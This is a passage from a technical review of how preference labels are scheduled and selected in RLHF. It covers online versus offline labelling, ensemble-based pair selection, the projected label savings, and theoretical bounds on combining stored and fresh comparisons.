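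Each pair enters the update in both orders. If the reward model gives the better response a probability of 0.8, then without $\epsilon$ the better response gets a push of +0.3 and the other a push of −0.3. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a value chosen here for illustration, the pushes are +0.35 and −0.25. Two equally good responses would each get +0.05.

Asghari and colleagues call $\epsilon$ an "affirmative nudge". Without it, the policy improved for a while and then got much worse. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a lower win rate than the nudge did.

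They don't explain why the nudge works. When the policy writes responses for the rater, it picks each token from only the five likeliest, so the nudge tends to raise the combined probability of those five. If the policy sampled from its full distribution instead, $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ would average to zero, and so would the nudge. When the update pushes down the worse responses, probability can shift to unlikely text, a problem DPO also has, and the nudge may prevent this by keeping probability on the likeliest tokens.

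The reward model matters too. Asghari and colleagues tried several ways of updating the policy directly from the labels, and the best did somewhat better than the offline schedule but much worse than the online one. One likely reason is that a reward model also supplies machine labels.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs, and the information-directed schedule labels only one. To choose it, the system uses an ensemble of 100 reward estimates that share most of one network. Each estimate includes the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. The trained networks learn to compensate for the random ones on responses like those already labelled, so the estimates agree on those responses but still differ on unfamiliar ones. These small networks increase the model's size by less than 5%.

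The system picks the pair for which the predicted choice probability varies most across the ensemble. Suppose three estimates of the probability that the first response is chosen are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for one pair, and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another. Both sets average 0.5, but their variances are 0 and 0.107. The estimates agree that the first pair is a toss-up, so a label would add little information. For the second pair, a label would show which estimates are wrong. D2PO's rule of choosing the pair with the closest scores can't distinguish these two cases.

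In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

### Where the tenfold saving comes from

The information-directed schedule is the online method that needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method with more than 200,000. Asghari and colleagues give the results as curves without numbers, so it is harder to tell how much of this saving came from continuous updating and how much from choosing pairs. According to a review of the paper in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the periodic and online schedules both helped but did not close the gap, so both continuous updating and choosing pairs seem to contribute.

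The comparison at 20,000 labels can't be used to judge the periodic schedule, whose first round lasts 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. Until that round ends, the labels are for the starting model's responses, just as in the offline schedule.

Other work gives a rough idea of how much of the tenfold saving comes from choosing pairs. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier research on choosing pairs reported two- to fivefold savings, and SEA's saving over ordinary online DPO falls in that range. If choosing pairs saved as much here, the other changes would have to account for another factor of two to five. This assumes that the two savings multiply, which nobody has checked.

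Choosing which pairs to label can save labels even when the policy never changes. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model fixed and trained only a reward model on the labels as they arrived. Their best method for choosing pairs, which also used uncertainty about rewards, reached high performance with far fewer labels.

### The projected thousandfold saving

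Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels under the information-directed schedule would be worth a billion offline labels, a saving of 1,000 times. They fitted a curve of the following form to the win rate of each schedule against the starting model:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the share of comparisons the policy loses falls as $n$ grows. At $b = 0.5$, for example, using four times as many labels halves that share.

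To find the saving, set the two curves equal and solve for the number of offline labels that gives the same win rate. Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\text{saving}(n) = \frac{n_{\text{offline}}}{n} = C\,n^{\,b_{\text{directed}}/b_{\text{offline}}\,-\,1},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The saving grows with $n$ only if the information-directed curve has the larger exponent. The paper doesn't state the fitted values, but the two reported savings imply their ratio. Going from a saving of 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million means a hundredfold increase over a fiftyfold range, so the ratio must be about 2.2. The projection is very sensitive to this number.

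| Ratio of the exponents | Saving at 20,000 labels | Saving at 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 10 | 71 |
| 2 | 10 | 500 |
| 2.2 | 10 | about 1,000 |

The projection also extends far beyond the data. There were 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so a million labels is at least five times as many as any run could have used, and a billion is at least 5,000 times as many.

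Both curves also rest on the assumption that the win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate, which is doubtful for the offline schedule. Ackermann and colleagues argue that even unlimited labels on the starting model's responses can leave a reward model wrong about later responses. The offline curve might therefore level off below the win rate that the information-directed schedule reaches. In that case no number of offline labels would match it, and the saving would be infinite instead of 1,000.

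The information-directed curve could also level off, which would make the saving smaller. The simulated rater uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so a policy that wins 99% of the time on every prompt must beat the starting model by 4.6 units of reward, and one that wins 99.9% of the time must beat it by 6.9. The fitted curve holds only if this reward advantage keeps growing, but there must be some limit to how good a 9-billion-parameter model's answers can be. Only the tenfold saving was measured, and the thousandfold saving depends on both curves keeping their shape.

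The measured saving comes from one model and one simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. Asghari and colleagues chose a rater much larger than Gemma so that its preferences would be too complex for the policy to copy easily. The rater also makes random mistakes, unlike the perfect raters in most of the robot experiments. But the same rater supplied both the training labels and the final win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would also have scored well.

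### Does choosing pairs help elsewhere?

Other recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether choosing pairs is worthwhile, partly because researchers choose the pairs for different purposes. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt and compared several rules for deciding which two answers to label. A large language model rated the answers. They used each resulting dataset to train both Tulu 3 8B, with DPO, and a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the base model in percentage points.

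| Pair chosen | After DPO (average of four tests) | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are probably good | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One probably good, one probably bad | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.8 points after DPO, and below 2 points for reward models, as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain comparison was no better than choosing at random for the reward model and clearly worse for DPO. The last two rules, which look for large differences in quality, did much better. DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules than with 60,000 random pairs. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the complete dataset without active selection.

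This is compatible with the DeepMind result, because Asghari and colleagues train the policy on more than the labelled pair. They use disagreement to choose which pair the rater sees, and the reward model learns from that label. The policy trains on the same pair and also on the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, which need no further labels. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DPO learns only from the labelled pair, so it learns little when the two answers are nearly equal. The answers there also came from other models, so the experiment tests how to choose pairs, not when to collect labels.

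*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active preference learning with choosing pairs at random, using online DPO on four models of up to 7 billion parameters. The active method picks the prompts where the policy's output is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating took about 20 times as long.

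Active selection did help preserve accuracy on standard benchmarks. When a small Gemma model trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and benchmark accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points on average with two of the raters. With active selection, it hardly changed. Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. However, their selection method doesn't use an ensemble, and Liu and colleagues, who developed SEA, had also found active preference learning less label-efficient than their own ensemble-based method. The result is therefore stronger evidence against that selection rule than against choosing pairs by disagreement.

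Choosing among many responses also uses up the sample budget. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues generate fewer samples by selecting promising prompts before the model answers them. This cut total computation for generation and training to about a third, but the paper doesn't measure any saving in human labels. Asghari and colleagues list prompt selection as a possible extension of their method.

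### Results with human raters

OpenAI tested the timing of labels with people as early as 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked raters to pick the best of four responses from a version of GPT-2. In the offline condition, all the labels were about the original model's text. In the online condition, the system began with some labels and collected the rest as the policy trained. By the time a fraction $t$ of training was complete, it had collected a fraction

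$$1-(1-t)^2$$

of the remaining labels. This is 44% after a quarter of training and 75% after half, so most labels arrive early, while the policy is changing its behaviour most. At 19 evenly spaced points in the label count, the system refitted the reward model from scratch to all labels so far, so old and new labels counted equally.

For summaries of Reddit posts, raters preferred the policy trained with online labels to the one trained with offline labels 71% of the time, and the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate. For two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a positive or a descriptive style, 5,000 online labels were no better than 5,000 offline ones, and the online policy won 50% and 52% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks needed so little data that it didn't matter when the labels were collected.

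Continuous labelling also made it harder to check the raters' work. On summaries, the researchers agreed with the hired raters only 46% of the time, when random guessing would give 25%. OpenAI's next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), therefore alternated between sending large batches to the raters and retraining on all the labels collected so far. The researchers also kept in closer contact with the raters. The paper's term for this schedule is "offline", but it resembles what Asghari and colleagues call periodic.

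#### Anthropic's weekly labels

Anthropic used a similar schedule on a larger scale. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected three sets of human comparisons about which response was more helpful:

- 44,000 comparisons of responses from the initial model, which had 52 billion parameters
- 52,000 comparisons using responses that an early reward model had selected, usually from 16 candidates
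- 22,000 comparisons over about five weeks of responses from policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the team replaced roughly every week

In each round, Bai and colleagues mixed the new labels with all the old ones, trained a new reward model on the mixture, and trained a new policy against that model. Even at the end, the weekly labels made up less than a fifth of the helpfulness comparisons. They wanted these labels because reward models were less reliable for high-scoring responses, which were rare in the older data. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, so they also collected labels on responses from several versions of the policy at once, which made the new labels only partly on-policy.

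Raters clearly preferred the final models to those trained without the weekly labels. But the final models also had more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy using the 44,000 labels on the initial model's responses and another using the same total, with about 15,000 from each of the three sets. All other settings were identical, and raters again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

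This is good evidence that newer labels can help more than additional old ones. It doesn't show how many labels this saves, because Bai and colleagues didn't test how many old labels it would take to match the mixture. A third of the mixture came from responses selected by a reward model, so the weekly labels may not account for all of the improvement. Bai and colleagues also mention that the raters probably improved during the project, which would have made later labels better under any collection schedule.

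The newer comparisons were also harder. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first set, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. As a policy improves, its responses become harder to tell apart, so later labels may be noisier as well as more relevant.

#### Would the tenfold saving survive with people?

No trial with human raters appears to have tested the DeepMind schedules. The closest evidence on choosing pairs comes from simulated control tasks, where *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on labels from crowd workers. No method did better with comparisons it chose than with random ones. The paper suggests this may be because the workers had different preferences.

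People's mistakes may also be less random than a simulator's. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in two datasets that raters' inconsistency was biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more labels would not cancel out such a bias.

Who the raters are also matters. Liu and colleagues point out that paid raters can compare a good response with a bad one without harming anyone else, as long as the label is informative. But when a chatbot asks its users to choose between two answers, both should be good. A rule that selects for disagreement might often show users an answer the system has little reason to trust.

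People also take time to answer. The DeepMind system updated after every 64 labels, so it had updated more than 300 times by the time it had 20,000. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with their raters, about 16 of DeepMind's batches, and Anthropic replaced its policies about once a week. Asghari and colleagues say the periodic schedule works better with shorter rounds, but they tested only rounds of 25,600 labels. A human labelling team would probably collect between 64 and 25,600 labels per update, and the saving in that range is unknown.

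## What can be proved about combining stored and fresh comparisons?

Theory supports combining stored and fresh comparisons under idealised conditions. If stored comparisons already contain information about some of the qualities raters care about, a learner needs fewer new labels because it can use them to learn about the other qualities. The proofs also explain why fresh comparisons become more informative as a policy improves. The formulas show how the number of labels needed grows with the difficulty of the problem, but their constants are too large or too uncertain to determine how many labels to collect.

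All the proofs below assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. Most also assume that the learner can represent the true reward or the best policy exactly, and that training finds the exact optimum.

### A response missing from the stored data

Coverage compares what a policy might write with what the stored data contain. If the stored responses come from the reference model, the usual measure is the largest ratio between the two models' probabilities:

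$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A policy that writes some response ten times as often as the reference model has a $C$ of at least 10. Global coverage requires one limit on $C$ that holds for every policy, including a policy that always writes the reference model's rarest response. Partial coverage requires a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

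Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. A and B are equally good, and the reference model writes each of them half the time. It never writes C, so the stored comparisons contain only A and B. Global coverage fails because any policy that sometimes writes C has an infinite ratio.

The best policy keeps A and B at 50% each. Suppose another policy gives them 45% each and gives C the remaining 10%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward that this policy implies under DPO's formula is $0.1 \times \log(0.45/0.5) \approx -0.01$ for both A and B, whose true reward is 0. The implied rewards are almost exactly right for every response in the data, yet the policy writes C 10% of the time, however bad C is. Its KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, so its score on the training objective (reward minus the KL penalty) is minus infinity.

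Song and colleagues, whose HyPO method an earlier section described, prove that DPO can fail in this way whenever global coverage is missing.

The penalty is infinite only if the reference model assigns C a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never does. If the probability were $10^{-50}$, the KL divergence would be about 11 and the penalty about 1.1, so a reward error of 0.01 would still cause a large loss.

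### Why fresh responses relax the requirement

Training with a reward model and fresh responses, as in PPO, avoids this failure if the reward model's scores have a limit. Suppose all scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy must do at least as well on the objective as the reference model, which pays no KL penalty. The most it can gain in reward is $2R'$, so

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le 2R'.$$

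With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL divergence is at most 20. The exact best policy can raise any response's probability by a factor of at most $e^{20}$, or about 500 million, so C would stay below $10^{-41}$. DPO has no such limit, because its implied reward is a log ratio that can grow indefinitely.

Song and colleagues turn this difference into two guarantees. If $\epsilon$ is the mean squared error of the rewards on the reference model's responses, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

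$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\ \text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{partial}}\sqrt{\epsilon}\ \text{ for training on fresh responses}.$$

The proof bounds the shortfall by the root-mean-square error in predicted reward differences, for pairs with one response from the best policy and one from the trained policy. Training controls this error only for the stored pairs, which come from the reference model. Each response can be up to $C$ times as common in the new pairs as in the stored ones, so a pair can be up to $C^2$ times as common, and the error can be up to $C$ times as large. If the error is 0.014 on stored pairs and $C = 10$, the shortfall is at most 0.14.

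Partial coverage can still be very poor. A policy with a KL divergence of 20 could write C about 18% of the time, which makes the ratio about $10^{49}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can grow exponentially. Their result therefore shows that the two kinds of training differ in principle, but it doesn't predict how much better PPO will do in practice. It also assumes that PPO finds the exact optimum. Both methods use the same stored labels, so the theorem concerns the value of fresh responses, not new labels.

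### Covering qualities instead of responses

No dataset contains every response, but a learner can often infer the value of one response from others that share its qualities. Theorists represent these qualities as a list of $d$ numbers, the features $\phi(x,y)$, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of them.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, C, A and B, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Each starts with a probability of one third. The stored data compare only A with B, and raters usually prefer A. If training makes A 7.4 times as likely as B, then because of the features, C must also become 7.4 times as likely as A. The probabilities are then 87% for C, 12% for A and 2% for B. Both stored responses have become less likely, while C, which is not in the data, has become more likely. If the reward follows the features, this is the right result, because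 C is the best of the three.

A comparison reveals something about a feature only if the two responses differ in it. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in features between the two responses in comparison $i$. The uncertainty about the reward in a direction $v$ is proportional to

$$u(v) = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_i \Delta_i\Delta_i^\top,$$

leaving out a small constant that keeps $\Sigma$ invertible. Suppose the features are length and politeness. If 400 comparisons differ by one unit in length alone and four differ by one unit in politeness alone, the uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$ for length and $1/\sqrt4 = 0.5$ for politeness. Another 100 labels would do far more good on politeness.

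*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this measure for both stored and new comparisons. With stored data alone, the method subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each estimated reward, which is called pessimism. The trained policy then falls short of any other policy by at most a multiple of $u(v)$, where $v$ is the average difference in features between that other policy and the reference model. The stored data therefore need to cover only the changes that would turn the reference model into a good policy. In the example, they would support improvements in length much better than improvements in politeness.

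### A guarantee for mixed data

In their hybrid method, Xiong and colleagues start with stored comparisons and add $m$ new ones in each of $T$ rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Fit the reward model to the stored comparisons and all new ones so far.
2. Compute the best policy for that reward model, with the usual KL penalty.
3. For each of $m$ prompts, draw one response from this policy and one from the reference model, and ask a person to compare them.

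If the stored and new comparisons are about equal in number, at least one of the policies falls short of the best by no more than roughly

$$\frac{d}{\kappa\sqrt m} + \frac{b\,C_{\text{cov}}}{\sqrt{mT}}.$$

The term with $C_{\text{cov}}$ depends on the stored data. $C_{\text{cov}}$ is large if these data contain little information about how the best policy differs from the reference model, and $b$ is a factor that grows with $\sqrt d$. The other term is the error that remains after the reward model is trained on new labels for the responses the learner is now producing. $\kappa$ measures how strongly choices depend on rewards when two responses differ greatly. It falls from 0.197 to 0.0066 when the limit on the reward weights rises from 1 to 5, because a rater who almost always picks the better response reveals little about how much better it is.

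For ten features, the theorem requires about 36 rounds. With $m = 10{,}000$ labels per round, or about 360,000 in total, and $\kappa = 0.197$, the error term for new labels is still about 0.5. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees very little. Its dependence on $m$ is more useful, since it implies that collecting four times as many labels per round halves this term.

Large developers can realistically mix data on this scale. Xiong and colleagues note that Meta used about 1.5 million stored comparisons and 1.4 million new ones for Llama 2. But their theorem requires the stored data to cover the best policy, and it doesn't show how much the stored data reduces the number of new labels needed.

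### When stored comparisons save new labels

*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) addresses both points with a method called HPO, which is unrelated to HyPO. In each round, HPO collects a new label on a pair of responses, one from the current policy and one from a policy built from earlier rounds. It then runs DPO on all the new pairs collected so far plus $S$ pairs drawn at random from the stored data. An extra term in the loss encourages exploration by lowering the probability of responses like those the learner has already sampled.

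After $T$ new labels, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1 + S/T)\,E}{T}},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the rewards. $E$ measures how much remains to explore, and stored pairs reduce it. But $S$ also appears in the factor $1 + S/T$. With as many stored pairs as new ones this factor is 2, and with nine times as many it is 10. A large stored dataset therefore improves the guarantee only if it reduces $E$ by more than it raises this factor.

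The bound is easier to interpret when the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. With $S$ proportional to $T$, it becomes

$$R_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{d\,d_{\text{hyb}}}{T}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of directions, out of $d$, that the stored comparisons cover poorly. The number of new labels needed for a given accuracy is proportional to $d \times d_{\text{hyb}}$. With 100 features, stored data that leave 10 directions poorly covered reduce it tenfold, while data that leave 90 reduce it by only a tenth. The stored responses don't have to be good. Two bad answers that differ in politeness can still show how much raters value politeness.

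Bose and colleagues compare this bound with lower bounds for learning from stored or new comparisons alone. In the worst case, any algorithm that uses only one of the two needs at least on the order of $d^2$ labels to reach a given accuracy. They conclude that combining the two is provably better whenever $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is meaningfully smaller than $d$.

That conclusion ignores the factor $R_{\max}e^{2R_{\max}}$, which appears in the hybrid bound but not in the lower bounds. The number of labels required by the hybrid bound is proportional to the square of this factor, which is about 55 when $R_{\max} = 1$. If the other constants were equal, $d_{\text{hyb}}$ would then have to be less than $d/55$ for the hybrid guarantee to beat the worst case for new labels alone. The lower bound for stored data also comes from a poorly covered example, whereas the hybrid method's advantage requires good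 coverage of most directions. Although the abstract mentions matching lower bounds, the paper's two lower-bound theorems concern methods that use only stored or only new labels, so they don't show whether a better hybrid method is possible.

The experiment is encouraging, but it used a simulation designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions and did not involve a language model. The simulated problem had 500 possible responses and 100 features. Methods that used only 500 stored pairs did poorly. HPO combined the same pairs with new ones and came closer to the best policy than purely online methods did with the same total number of comparisons.

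### How each round improves the next

Kim and colleagues show that fresh comparisons can become more informative without deliberate exploration. They analyse strictly on-policy DPO, which trains only on the newest batch in each round.

Their measure of coverage compares how much responses vary. If the target policy's responses vary 50 times as much in some direction as the current policy's, the coverage factor is at least 50, and the current policy's pairs reveal little about that direction. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the current policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds, and $C(r_k)$ the worst coverage factor at that distance. After a round with $n$ labels,

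$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{C(r_k)}{n},$$

where one "label" here stands for however many real ones the constants require. A smaller distance gives better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative and reduces the distance again.

The table shows an example with a starting distance of 3, 100 labels per round and $C(r) = e^{2r}$, the general upper limit in this setting. A label's information is inversely proportional to the coverage factor, so the last column gives the number of round-5 labels that would carry as much information as each batch.

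| Round | Coverage factor | Distance afterwards | Batch's value in round-5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 2.01 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 56 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 0.21 | 29 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.12 | 84 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 0.11 | 100 |

If all 500 labels were on the starting model's responses, the coverage factor would stay at 403 and the final distance would be 0.90. Reaching a distance of 0.11 that way would take about 31,500 labels.

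The process works only if the batches are large enough, which in this example means about 45 labels per round. With 40, the first estimate of the distance would be 3.2, which is no improvement on 3. On-policy training also can't start to improve a model that almost never writes informative responses. This may be why Phi-2, the weakest model in an earlier section, gained nothing from a round of training on its own pairs.

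In general, reaching a distance of $\epsilon$ from a starting distance of $R$ takes a number of labels on the order of

$$\frac{C(R)}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ offline}, \qquad \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; C(R)\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right)\ \text{ on-policy}.$$

Poor initial coverage multiplies the total number of comparisons that offline learning needs, but it increases the number for on-policy learning mainly at the beginning. Under a slightly stronger assumption, Kim and colleagues show that the best schedule has large early batches, smaller ones as coverage improves, and a large final batch for precision.

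The constants are discouraging. With 100 features and the most favourable values of the other quantities, the guarantee for a single round requires more than 100 million times the coverage factor in labels. The offline rate also describes a worst case, in which the starting model rarely writes the informative responses.

Kim and colleagues' experimental results go in the direction the theory predicts. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 45.4% after three on-policy rounds, compared with 41.3% after three passes over fixed pairs. On summaries of Reddit posts, on-policy DPO kept improving for five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off after one pass. But each of those rounds added newly labelled pairs for every prompt, so on-policy DPO had five times as many labels by the end, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of fresher labels from the effect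 of more labels.

### Are old batches still worth keeping?

Kim and colleagues' result weakens the case for keeping the oldest data, but not the case for keeping recent data. Their algorithm discards every batch after one round and still learns quickly, so the fast rate doesn't require old labels. That isn't a reason to discard them, because an old label is still valid evidence if the Bradley-Terry model is correct and the policy can represent the target.

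In the example above, the first batch is worth less than one label by round 5. But the four old batches together are worth about 116, mostly because of rounds 3 and 4. Adding them to the last round's training would reduce the final distance from 0.11 to 0.08 without any more labels. The theorem doesn't cover this, and the experiments don't test it.

The calculation fails if the learner can't represent the truth, since old labels can then mislead it, as Ackermann and colleagues argued.

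Kim and colleagues also show that a hybrid sampler can learn in only two rounds. It takes half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen in advance to cover all directions of the features. The number of labels it needs, on the order of $dR^2/\epsilon^2$, no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. This guarantee requires a fixed set chosen in this way, so it does not apply to an ordinary archive of old comparisons. Finding such a set requires a calculation over every possible response to every prompt, which is impossible for a language model.

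### Stored labels from an unreliable rater

The proofs so far treat stored and new labels as equally trustworthy. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, allow the rater to be incompetent in two ways. If the true reward has feature weights $\theta$, the rater judges by a personal version $\vartheta$ and prefers behaviour $\tau$ to $\tau'$ with probability

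$$\sigma\big(a\,\langle\phi(\tau)-\phi(\tau'),\,\vartheta\rangle\big), \qquad \vartheta \sim \mathcal N(\theta,\, I/\lambda^2).$$

$a$ measures how deliberate the rater's choices are. At $a = 0$, the rater chooses at random. If the rater's own scores for two behaviours differ by 1, the rater picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at $a = 1$ and 99% of the time at $a = 5$. $\lambda$ measures how well the rater knows what is good. At $\lambda = 10$, each weight is typically off by 0.1.

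The PSPL algorithm first uses the stored comparisons to form a probability distribution over possible rewards and over how the environment responds to actions. It then repeatedly draws two candidates from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and asks the rater to compare the results.

The guarantee says that after $K$ new comparisons the expected shortfall is at most on the order of

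$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta_2\,S^2AH^3}{K}}, \qquad \delta_2 \approx e^{-\frac N4(1-q)^3},$$

for an environment with $S$ situations, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per attempt. $N$ is the number of stored comparisons, and $q$ is an upper limit on the rater's error rate. With 100 stored labels, a limit of 0.5 reduces the bound to about a fifth of its value without them, while a limit of 0.9 barely changes it. The formula has no term for which actions the stored data contain, so it must rely on their being varied enough.

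The paper's formula for the limit $q$ seems to contain a misprint. As printed, it gives a lower limit for a less knowledgeable rater, but the paper's discussion and experiments suggest the opposite. The experiments used two small control problems with simulated raters, and PSPL did better when it had more stored labels or labels from a more competent rater.

The practical version needs values for $a$ and $\lambda$, which a developer with an old dataset would have to estimate. A low $\lambda$ loosens the link between the rater's apparent preferences and the estimated true reward, but it can't show which way the rater is wrong. Fresh labels from the same rater, as in PSPL, can't show this either, because random mistakes average out but a mistaken $\vartheta$ affects every answer.

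Real datasets also pool raters with different preferences. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that pairwise choices alone can't identify the mixture of preferences, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If the stored data compare only A with B and B with C, a Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly and predicts that 80% of raters would prefer A to C. The true figure is 33%. Fresh comparisons of A with C would reveal the conflict, but no reward function could fit all three results.
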